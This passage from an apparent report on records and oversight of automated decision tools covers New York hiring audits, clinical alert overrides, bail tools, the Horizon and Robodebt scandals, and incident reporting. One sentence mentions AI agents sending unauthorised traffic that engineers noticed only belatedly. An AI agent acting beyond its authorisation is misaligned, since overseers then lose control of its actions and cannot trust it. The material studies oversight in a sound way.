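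Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt. Voluntary forms have the same weakness, but when the law requires a report, the ambiguity also protects employers from enforcement. An organisation that wants to know whether its departments complete their templates should first list every AI tool in use, including those that supposedly need no template.

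Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports that the students collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Withholding a poor result can save an employer money, because the city can fine it at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected candidates win a much larger discrimination case.

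Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Those reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They also noticed that missing data could hide a poor result. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 80 of them advance. In the most extreme case, the 80 who advance are all men and the 120 who do not are all women, and the true ratio is about 0.59. The real figure is probably much closer to 0.9, but a reader cannot tell unless the report includes the number of missing answers, which some reports left unclear.

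Official checks caught little of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

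The 17 are potential violations, and the agency might have had grounds to reject some of them. Even so, the difference shows how much the result of a check depends on who reads the form. The city is now investing in more skilled reviewers. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the agency has a new research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to the agency's staff of 450.

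### When a form can stop a system

A completed form blocks nothing unless someone who can refuse permission reads it and some answers lead to a refusal. Existing schemes differ greatly in this respect.

| Form | Who must complete it | What can block the system |
|---|---|---|
| Model card on Hugging Face | In general, nobody | Nothing |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | At the highest level, the Treasury Board can refuse approval |
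| UK transparency record | Central government departments | Nothing |
| New York bias audit | Employers that use a covered hiring tool | A missing audit, but not a bad result |

The New York law provides one of the few documented cases in which a form changed how an organisation used AI. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, in order to comply with the law. This supports the view that a form has to be a condition of use, because the employer could have kept using the tools there if the audit had been optional. But the employer avoided the paperwork by giving up the tools in one city, without any official having read a form and found a fault. Applicants elsewhere still faced the same software. Nobody knows whether New York applicants were better off, since human recruiters can be biased too.

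In a second case, an employer published an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, or it may only have hidden the result. It did not reply when the researchers asked.

Bad audit results have so far had few direct consequences. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under New York City's guidance, employers need not act on the outcome of a bias audit. But in December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. An employer that keeps using a tool after a poor audit now runs a clearer legal risk. That may lead some employers to replace a biased tool and others to avoid publishing or commissioning an audit.

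A form may sometimes prevent harm without a formal approval. The benefits manager might have discovered the double payslip while testing the tool for her template, and asked the supplier to fix it before anyone lost a payment. Public records would rarely show this, because an organisation normally publishes the finished form but not the faults it corrected while preparing it. But this depends on a manager being willing to delay her own project. A manager under pressure to deliver savings by April is more likely to write "back pay and corrected payslips can inflate income" and go ahead, as the benefits manager did.

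If the office wanted its template to work as a barrier, the head of benefits could set a limit in advance, for example that no more than 3 in every 100 "stop" recommendations may be wrong. The tool got 6 in 100 wrong, so it would have failed. The template would also need to include how many of the 2,000 past cases in the test led to a "stop" recommendation, which it currently omits. If 500 did, and 30 of those were wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 4% and 8%, and the tool clearly fails. If only 50 did, and 3 were wrong, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%, and the head of benefits should order a larger test before deciding.

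### Fixed fields and free text

One argument for fixed fields is that people forget to mention things they know are important. The doctors in the I-PASS study already knew that a colleague on the night shift needs to hear what might go wrong, but they mentioned it much more reliably once the form had a place for it. Fields also make omissions easier to notice. A reader can see that someone left "known weakness" empty, but may not notice that a two-page memo never mentions weaknesses.

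Fixed fields also make audits easier to compare. New York requires employers to publish certain statistics, but it sets no common file format and does not collect the audits centrally. Employers therefore published PDF reports, slide presentations and web pages, and some replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and putting the results into a single table before they could compare tools or years. If employers had entered the same numbers in one online form, the city agency could have picked out the lowest impact ratios in minutes.

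But fixed fields record only what their designer anticipated. No designer would have thought of a tick box for corrected payslips, and the benefits manager could record that weakness only because she could write in her own words. Readers also need free text to interpret the numbers. In the New York reports, the tables gave selection rates and impact ratios, while the text and footnotes explained which data the auditor had used and from what period, if the report included this at all. An impact ratio of 0.95 is much less reassuring if a footnote says that it comes from test data and not from the employer's own applicants.

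Free-text fields are easy to fill with empty statements, as in the superficial safety sections of model cards, and the answers are hard to count. An office can reduce both problems by choosing between numbers and free text for each field. The error rate, the number of cases tested and the date of the test should be numbers. Known weaknesses should be free text, and the form should ask for one real case in which the tool was wrong, because an example is harder to fake than a general warning.

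Each field also needs a "not tested" option. An empty box for limitations could mean that the developer found none, never looked, or recorded them elsewhere, and the studies of model cards cannot distinguish these cases. The manager of a benefits office may not know how the tool treats people with two employers. If the manager can tick "not tested", the head of benefits knows what to ask for before letting the tool recommend stopping anyone's help with rent.

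## What records have shown in working organisations

For years, hospitals have collected doctors' short reasons for rejecting a computer's advice. If a doctor prescribes a drug that could react badly with another, or harm a patient with weak kidneys, the prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor then changes the prescription or overrides the alert, often picking a reason from a list. These alerts typically follow fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the records resemble a benefits office's log of overrides. Researchers have checked some of these records against patients' charts.

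### What doctors enter when they dismiss an alert

Doctors at one hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions (92%), according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The stock reasons they chose were "will monitor as recommended" (33% of overrides), that they would adjust the dose (27%), and that the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%). They selected no reason for 13% of overrides and typed their own for fewer than 1%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists the same three reasons among the most common for overriding interaction alerts.

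The entry "Will monitor as recommended" doesn't show whether the doctor did the monitoring, so a reviewer has to look in the chart for the later blood test or heart tracing. Some doctors who overrode allergy alerts instead reported that the allergy information in the patient's records was inaccurate. This entry is more useful because someone can check it, and correcting the records prevents the same false alert next time.

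Letting people explain their decisions in free text does not guarantee better reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 496 overrides by 62 prescribers in primary care. They selected "other" as the reason 98 times but added an explanation only 18 times. Six of those explanations were that another clinician had recommended the drug, which does not explain why it was safe.

Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. The most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. Results for other alerts differ widely. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found from patients' charts that only 85 of 289 overrides (29%) of alerts about kidney function were appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found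 that prescribers initially accepted only 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions, but that most of the overrides were justified. Some of those alerts concerned two blood thinners that were prescribed within 14 days of each other but never for use at the same time.

A high override rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether the overrides were justified. Doctors were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, which they did 78% of the time, but usually right to override the severe-interaction alerts, which they did about 88% of the time. The evidence that they were right about the severe-interaction alerts is somewhat weak, because it rests on how seldom pharmacists recommended a change. The pharmacists overrode more than 90% of two common types of alert, so they may have missed the same problems as the doctors.

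The logs were more useful for deciding what to investigate. Of the 584 prescribers who received kidney alerts, 40 triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode about 90% of those. A hospital could start by reviewing those prescribers' charts. The blood-thinner alerts pointed to a fault in the software's 14-day window, which retraining doctors would not fix.

Doctors give reasons only when they override an alert, so when they follow a wrong one, there is no recorded reason to examine. These studies also do not show whether having to choose a reason made doctors prescribe more safely.

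### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment estimated how likely a defendant was to be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Judges had to give a reason if they departed from the recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. *Roadblock to Reform*, published by the American Constitution Society, likewise found that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations.

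Having to give a reason evidently did not keep judges following the recommendation for long. The requirement may have had some effect at first, but it was introduced together with the compulsory risk assessment, so the overall figures cannot show how much it contributed. It is also unclear whether judges should have followed the recommendation more often, since they may know things about a defendant that the tool does not take into account.

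Albright, an economist, studied a change in Kentucky's recommendations to judges that left the risk predictions the same. The recommendations affected judges' decisions separately from the predictions. A log that stores a risk score but not the recommendation attached to it would omit part of what influenced the judge.

Counting overrides also revealed a racial disparity. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a paper by Albright, which found that judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Each override could have had a plausible reason recorded beside it, so a supervisor who read only a few might not have noticed the pattern.

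### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave staff a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

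A software fault then fed the tool zeros in place of some of the families' data, so staff saw wrong scores in some cases. The researchers compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits suggest they were right to do so. More than half of the investigated cases that had scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

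This is some of the best evidence that experienced staff can resist automation bias in real work, but the staff in this study still investigated most of the cases marked mandatory by mistake. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. A "mistake" here means that the displayed score differed from the intended one, so the child may still have been at risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working conditions helped. Staff heard the call, had learned the job before the tool arrived, and could open the original records, where the data were still correct. The benefits caseworker can also open the original documents, but she has to click a link to see the payslips. A colleague who has only worked with the tool might not know what to look for in them.

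The researchers could not recreate the faulty scores afterwards, so the study was possible only because the county had kept the scores that staff saw, which many logs leave out. Staff corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. The researchers suggest that staff might have found it if the screen had displayed the data behind each score. An override protects only one family, and the software keeps making the same mistake until someone investigates why the overrides cluster.

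### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon, which the UK's Post Office introduced in 2000, is ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it shows what can happen when an organisation trusts software over the people who use it. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office made the subpostmaster who ran it pay the difference. More than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

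The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that Horizon, the system Fujitsu ran for the Post Office, had about 30 bugs that could have affected branch accounts. Fujitsu kept detailed records of the system's behaviour throughout. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), these included data on every keystroke in the branches. Fujitsu staff also opened a ticket for each problem the helpline passed to them and kept a log of known errors.

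The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this information. But its contract limited how many times a year it could request keystroke data, and in 2009 staff objected to a defendant's request because of the cost. In disputes, staff used summary data that Fraser called confusing and contradictory. Subpostmasters had even less information. They could not dispute a figure within Horizon, and if they challenged it through the helpline, the Post Office still treated the amount as an undisputed debt.

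People raised the alarm repeatedly, as the Court of Appeal's account shows.

| Year | Who raised the alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Subpostmasters reported "phantom" sales, which Royal Mail's own engineers also saw | Fujitsu blamed the people operating the system |
| 2009 | Computer Weekly magazine and two members of parliament | A Post Office report in 2010 called Horizon robust |
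| 2010 | Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug affecting about 40 branches | Their notes warned that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known |
| 2013 | A subpostmaster reported a "phantom" cheque | A senior official replied that "we have enough on" |
| 2013 | Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office | He warned that it had failed to tell defendants about bugs |

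The 2010 report helps explain why correction took so long. Rod Ismay, who wrote it, warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. He also warned that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions and would face questions about people already in prison. The Post Office brought these prosecutions itself, so it had strong reasons not to find anything in the fault records it was entitled to read.

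Ismay also cited past prosecutions in support of Horizon. That was circular, because the Post Office had relied on Horizon's figures to win them. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it treated every stopped payment that nobody overturned as proof that its tool was right.

Another obstacle was treating each fault separately. A ticket from May 2000 describes a discrepancy of £6,343.07 that doubled to £12,686.14. In 2018 an internal document reported three cases of doubling in a single week. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister called these "individual instances of individual problems", and they did have different causes. Fraser thought the Post Office should have noticed the pattern by then. Incident forms that record only a probable cause can hide such a pattern, so they also need a field for what people saw, such as "amount doubled".

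By the time of the 2021 appeal, the Post Office had conceded that 39 of the 42 people appealing had not had a fair trial. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office maintained "the fiction" that Horizon's data were always accurate. The inquiry has not yet published its full account of how this happened. In July, its chair wrote that the other five volumes were some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

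### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt went wrong in a different way, because it could produce a false debt even from accurate data. The scheme averaged tax office income data over time and compared it with the incomes that benefit claimants had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that income while on benefits.

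Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. A royal commission's 2023 report called it "neither fair nor legal", words that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

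Some important legal advice about the scheme never reached the people in charge. Lawyers Weekly reports that officials left advice from the law firm Clayton Utz in draft and never gave it to the head of the social services department, who said she learned of it only in November 2019. Leaving advice in draft allows an organisation to hold a warning without anyone having to respond to it. The department's lawyers still paid the firm's invoice, and the commission found no record of how they decided to pay for unfinished advice.

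The commission heard that officials also ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, investigated the scheme but did not pursue the legal questions far enough. The Canberra Times reports that the commission thought the Ombudsman should at least have formally recommended that the human services department get outside legal advice.

The commission blamed the structure of government as well as individuals. It criticised "woefully inadequate record keeping practices" and the division of responsibilities between agencies, according to the Goulburn Post. It also found that the 2015 proposal for the scheme was likely to mislead the cabinet committee that considered it. Better records of individual debts might have helped claimants challenge the debts sooner, but they would not have corrected that proposal.

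### Four ways a record can fail

Records failed in four different ways in these two cases, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Sometimes there was no record. Seema Misra, whom the Post Office successfully prosecuted in 2010, said that her trainer had called the helpline about a shortfall, followed its instructions and seen the shortfall double. The Post Office replied that it had no record of the call and that transaction logs from her training were no longer available. In 2013, after the Post Office set up weekly calls to collect reports of Horizon faults, Clarke heard that someone had ordered the minutes of those calls destroyed. Automatic logging and longer storage can help prevent data loss, but staff who want to avoid leaving evidence can still move the discussion to where it isn't recorded.

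Other records were false. Fujitsu could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts that looked as though the subpostmaster had made them. An AI agent acting under a caseworker's login could create the same problem in a benefits office, so agents need their own identities. *Prosecutions and Appeals* (2021), a working paper on the scandal, also cites evidence that Fujitsu sometimes recorded unexplained faults or actual bugs as user errors. Robodebt's averaged incomes were misleading because the scheme treated these estimates as what someone had earned in a given fortnight. A hash chain would have preserved such entries without revealing that they were false or misleading. Forms need a "cause unknown" option, and calculated figures need a label that distinguishes them from observed ones.

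Horizon's keystroke data are the clearest example of records that the people deciding a case did not read. Fraser could think of no sensible reason for not consulting them in a dispute. Giving the accused a right to see such data would help, since nobody has a stronger reason to look. But reading the records is not always enough. In the OpenAI case that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, engineers saw the agents' unauthorised traffic about two months before they understood its significance.

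People read the warning about the phantom sales of 2001 and rejected it. The ticket noted that Royal Mail's engineers had seen the transactions themselves, so Fujitsu did not have to rely on the subpostmaster's word. More detail would probably have changed nothing. The complaint should have gone to someone who was not responsible for Horizon's reputation and who had the power to suspend the demand for money.

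The benefits office could distinguish these failures after a wrongly stopped payment.

| Failure | What an investigator would find | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No record | The finance system has a stopped payment, but the log has no entry | Prevent the payment system from accepting a decision without an entry |
| False record | The entry says "opened payslips", but the document system shows that nobody did | Have software record which documents staff open |
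| Nobody read the record | The entry shows unopened payslips, but no reviewer opened it | Send such entries to a reviewer before the rent is due |
| Someone rejected the warning | A caseworker reported double payslips, and a manager closed the report as "user error" | Let someone outside the benefits team reopen the report and suspend the tool |

An organisation that responds to every failure by logging more is likely to fix only the first. Horizon already recorded every keystroke.

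### Why disasters are a biased sample

Governments set up inquiries after great harm, so inquiries mostly examine records that failed to prevent it. Suppose 100 offices have a serious software fault. In 90 of them, a log helps someone find the fault within a month, but in the other ten the fault goes on to ruin people's lives. An inquiry into those ten would find only failed records, although logs had worked in 90% of the offices. The real success rate could be far lower than in this example, and inquiries alone cannot establish it.

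Inquiries have one great advantage over routine studies because they can obtain documents that an organisation would rather keep private. The lawyers acting for the Post Office in the appeals reviewed millions of documents, and the Court of Appeal saw Clarke's advice, which Fraser had not seen. Inquiries can therefore show how an organisation failed to act on a warning, but not how often this happens.

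Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a helpline receives 1,000 complaints about missing money, of which 950 result from users' mistakes and 50 from software faults. A manager who always blames the user will be right in 95% of cases but will wrongly blame 50 people. Investigating every complaint in full might be too expensive, but investigating 60 chosen at random would give a roughly 95% chance of including at least one software fault. If the investigators recognised the fault, the manager would know that "user error" was not a safe assumption. Some of Fujitsu's investigations took more than a year, so even 60 could be a lot of work.

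Errors that staff catch early are much harder to study. Allegheny County is unusual because it kept the evidence and let researchers publish what had happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are not uncommon but are rarely discussed openly. If a benefits caseworker spots a double payslip and continues the payment, the claimant never knows anything was wrong, and the log may contain only "Override: yes". If the caseworker added "payroll data contains two versions of one payslip", the data manager could search for the same fault in other claimants' files.

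## Incident reporting in hospitals and aviation

A caseworker who notices a double payslip can help other claimants only by reporting it to someone who can correct the payroll data. Pilots and nurses have filed similar reports for decades. Hospitals took the idea partly from aviation, but researchers have studied its results much more closely in hospitals.

### From an event to a repair

An incident report does little good unless several other people do something with it.

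| Step | In the benefits office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The tool adds two versions of a payslip together | Nobody notices |
| Report | A caseworker files an incident report | She fears blame or has no time |
| Triage | The head of benefits sorts reports by possible harm and likelihood of recurrence | The report waits behind dozens of trivial ones |
| Investigation | The data manager looks for the cause and for other affected claimants | The inquiry ends at "caseworker did not open payslips" |
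| Change | The data manager corrects the payroll data | The office sends everyone a reminder instead |
| Feedback | The office tells staff what it found and changed | The caseworker hears nothing and doesn't bother next time |

The steps form a cycle because feedback affects whether people report the next event. Triage matters more as the number of reports grows. In February 2026 the US aviation reporting system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 246 reports.

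### A receiver with no power to punish

That system exists because a warning reached too few people. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the details to other companies.

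The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect such warnings, but it also penalises pilots who break its rules, so they had good reason not to report their own violations to it. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and NASA receives the reports. Anyone can file one, although most come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics.

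The reports are confidential but not anonymous. A NASA analyst reads each one and removes whatever could identify the reporter but keeps the details of the incident. Many of the analysts are retired pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the person did so inadvertently, reported it within 10 days and has not been found in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name.

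A benefits office that copied the FAA's terms would have to decide what "inadvertent" means. Misreading a payslip is an honest mistake, but a caseworker who regularly skips payslips to save time does so on purpose. The terms would not protect her, although her report may be more useful. The office might do better to protect anyone who promptly admits a shortcut, and to discipline only people who make false entries or keep taking shortcuts after a warning.

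### Has ASRS made flying safer?

NASA, which runs ASRS, has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It says the reports contributed to several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in critical phases of flight, and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. These claims are plausible, but NASA is describing its own programme, and each change had other supporters. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

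*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) reports that the risk on US commercial flights had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. But aircraft, engines and flight simulators also improved in those decades. ASRS opened to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of American airlines without it. Researchers can't simply subtract the effect of better technology either, because the reports led to some of those improvements. The 2.3 million reports very probably did some good, but nobody can say how many lives they saved.

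Madsen and colleagues asked whether airlines improve after near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines made safety changes after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only where the signs of major risk were obvious. Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that those that look harmless may be overlooked. A benefits manager is even more likely to ignore a double payslip that a caseworker caught in time, since nobody lost any money.

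### What hospitals changed after reports

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015), the most thorough review of hospital reporting, covers 43 studies published between 1999 and 2014. Eight compared incident reports with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at what hospitals did with the reports.

The eight comparisons gave no strong evidence that incident reports work better than the alternatives, but different methods found different problems. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reported near misses and faulty equipment that did not appear in patients' medical records, while the records showed infections and unrelieved pain that nobody had reported. In an English hospital, the records showed unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, none of which staff had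 reported. An office that relies only on incident reports, or only on its decision log, would presumably miss some problems too.

In 33 of the other 35 studies, hospitals corrected a procedure or made another practical change. One cancer department, for example, hid the radiation settings that a patient was not currently using, so that staff could not select them by mistake. However, few studies measured whether patients came to less harm. Twelve described staff training, but only one had evidence that it directly reduced errors. In a Canadian hospital, classes on preventing incompatible blood transfusions left the error rate unchanged. All four studies of new technology reported success. These results suggest that the benefits office should correct its payroll data before it retrains anyone. However, many of the studies were hospitals' descriptions of their own projects, and people seldom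 write up a project that failed.

Some of the apparent improvements are also hard to interpret because hospitals measured them with the same incident reports. A secure hospital in Wales changed its staffing after reports showed when violence and self-harm were most common, and reported incidents then fell significantly over two years. Patients may have become safer, but staff may also have reported less because they were tired of filling in forms. Trinity Health, an American hospital group, used a more independent measure. Its death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 26%. But it had also made other safety changes, and could not say how much of the fall was due to reporting.

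Stavropoulou and colleagues also looked for what the organisational theorists Argyris and Schön called double-loop learning, in which an organisation changes its goals or policies. In single-loop learning, it corrects an error but keeps them as they are. Correcting the payroll data would be single-loop learning for the benefits office. Double-loop learning might lead it to ask whether it should ever stop a rent payment before speaking to the claimant. Ten studies suggested that something like double-loop learning had happened, usually by saying that the safety culture had improved, but none had convincing evidence. Most had not been designed to look for it, so they may have missed it.

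Reporting also takes a lot of staff time. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that it took up the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees in Britain's National Health Service.

The review suggests that reporting works better when staff have a clear definition of an incident, when clinical teams run the system themselves, and when the system is part of a wider safety programme. Having clinical teams run the system need not conflict with aviation's use of an independent receiver, because the two solve different problems. An outsider helps when people are afraid of their manager, while a local team knows how the work is done and can change it. An organisation could have both if an outsider received the reports, removed the names and passed the facts to the team.

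Little is known about how to get people to report more incidents. For their 2012 Cochrane review, *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, Parmelli and colleagues found only four eligible studies, which were too weak to support any advice. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined 15 studies from seven countries in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*. Staff under-reported near misses, feared the consequences of reporting and often received no feedback. Most of this evidence comes from surveys, interviews and collections of reports, so it is more useful for identifying obstacles to reporting than for working out how to remove them.

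### Why a safer hospital can file more reports

Suppose one hospital has 100 incidents in a month and staff report 10% of them, while another has 60 and staff report 30%.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Hospital B | 60 | 30% | 18 |

Hospital B has 40% fewer incidents than Hospital A but files 80% more reports. A regulator who ranked the hospitals by number of reports would wrongly send inspectors to Hospital B, and its managers would learn to discourage reporting.

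In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.88 million reports from 148 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. At the time, the regulator used reporting rates to help judge how safe each trust was. Yet the number of reports per 100 admissions had almost no correlation with death rates (−0.01) and no significant correlation with patients' ratings of their care.

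Reporting rates were higher in trusts where staff said that the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20), and lower where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak and do not prove that encouragement or feedback caused the extra reports, but they fit the idea that a count of reports partly measures people's willingness to report.

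Death rates are an imperfect test, because about 70% of the reported incidents caused no harm and many deaths have nothing to do with errors. The study therefore does not show that reporting is useless, though it is good evidence against ranking hospitals by their reports. Counts may be more informative for events that nobody can overlook. Howell and colleagues initially found a small but significant association between a trust's death rate and the number of deaths that staff reported as incidents.

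A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a drop in reports from charter airlines as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. It then says the foundation will check that the cause is not "reporting fatigue", but that check should come before any conclusion about safety.

The benefits office could estimate its reporting rate from the random sample of decisions that it re-checks. If reviewers find 20 wrong decisions, and staff had already filed incident reports on three of them, the reporting rate is about 15%. At that rate, 18 reports would suggest roughly 120 errors. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%, which would mean between about 50 and 600 errors. A larger sample would improve the estimate, but even a rough one would show the manager that there were probably many more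 errors than reports.

### Where reports and warnings get lost

In a similar comparison for hospitals, reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked for harm in the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then checked whether the hospitals knew about it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harmful events.

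In July 2025 the inspector general published a new check, based on patients who had left hospital in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harmful events (35%) and missed 49%, while the rest were unclear. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because it includes other kinds of monitoring as well as incident reports. Hospitals most often found the events by reviewing medical records, according to OR Manager (2025), so staff reports alone would have caught fewer.

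Hospitals gave enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to show whether they had followed up. They had investigated 17 of those 48 and made changes after 11. If the 48 are typical, about 8 in every 100 harmful events, captured or not, led to a change. Hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 to federal or state authorities but reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

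Staff also miss events for reasons other than fear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that, in many cases, staff did not think of the event as harm or said that they did not normally record such things. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies agree on a common definition of harm. The agencies accepted the recommendation but had not carried it out when the inspector general's office last updated its public tracker in 2026. Near misses cause even more confusion. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on nurses, describes interviews with 12 staff at an Australian hospital, all of whom thought that colleagues under-reported near misses, although some did not regard a near miss as an error.

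Other people know what to report but see no point in it. Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, surveyed health and social care staff in Finland. In free-text answers, 52 people who filed reports made 65 remarks about what happened afterwards. The most common complaint, made 19 times, was that reports rarely led to real change. Another 14 remarks were about teams not discussing reports together, 12 about a lack of feedback and seven about blame. One person wrote that after they had filed many reports, their unit manager asked what was wrong with them. The survey had not asked about these problems, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to write, so the numbers do not show how common each problem is.

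Koskiniemi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only 3% of reported incidents ended with a written recommendation for preventing a repeat. In another study they cite, more than 60% of staff at a university hospital said that reporting could lead to disciplinary action.

Anonymous forms might reduce that fear, but they make problems harder to fix. Some Finnish managers complained that they could not tell which resident a report was about, and lost time finding out. A benefits office would have the same difficulty if a report left out the case number. NASA's approach seems better, because the person who first reads a report has all the details and removes the names afterwards.

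### One problem at a time

Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, designed the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop to repair the whole incident-reporting cycle. They designed it for nurses and first used it on medication errors. The nurses and managers of a ward choose one problem to focus on instead of collecting reports about everything. Nurses learn to describe the conditions that led to an incident, such as noise or a confusing screen, and get reminders for a few months to report the chosen problem. A designated "champion" investigates, and the ward's managers then decide what to change and tell the nurses.

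*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes two small tests without control groups. On two wards in 2019, reports rose from four to ten a week, and the share about near misses rose from about 6% to 47%. The researchers then refined the method and tried it on another ward, where medication reports fell from 48 in the six months before the test to 41 during it.

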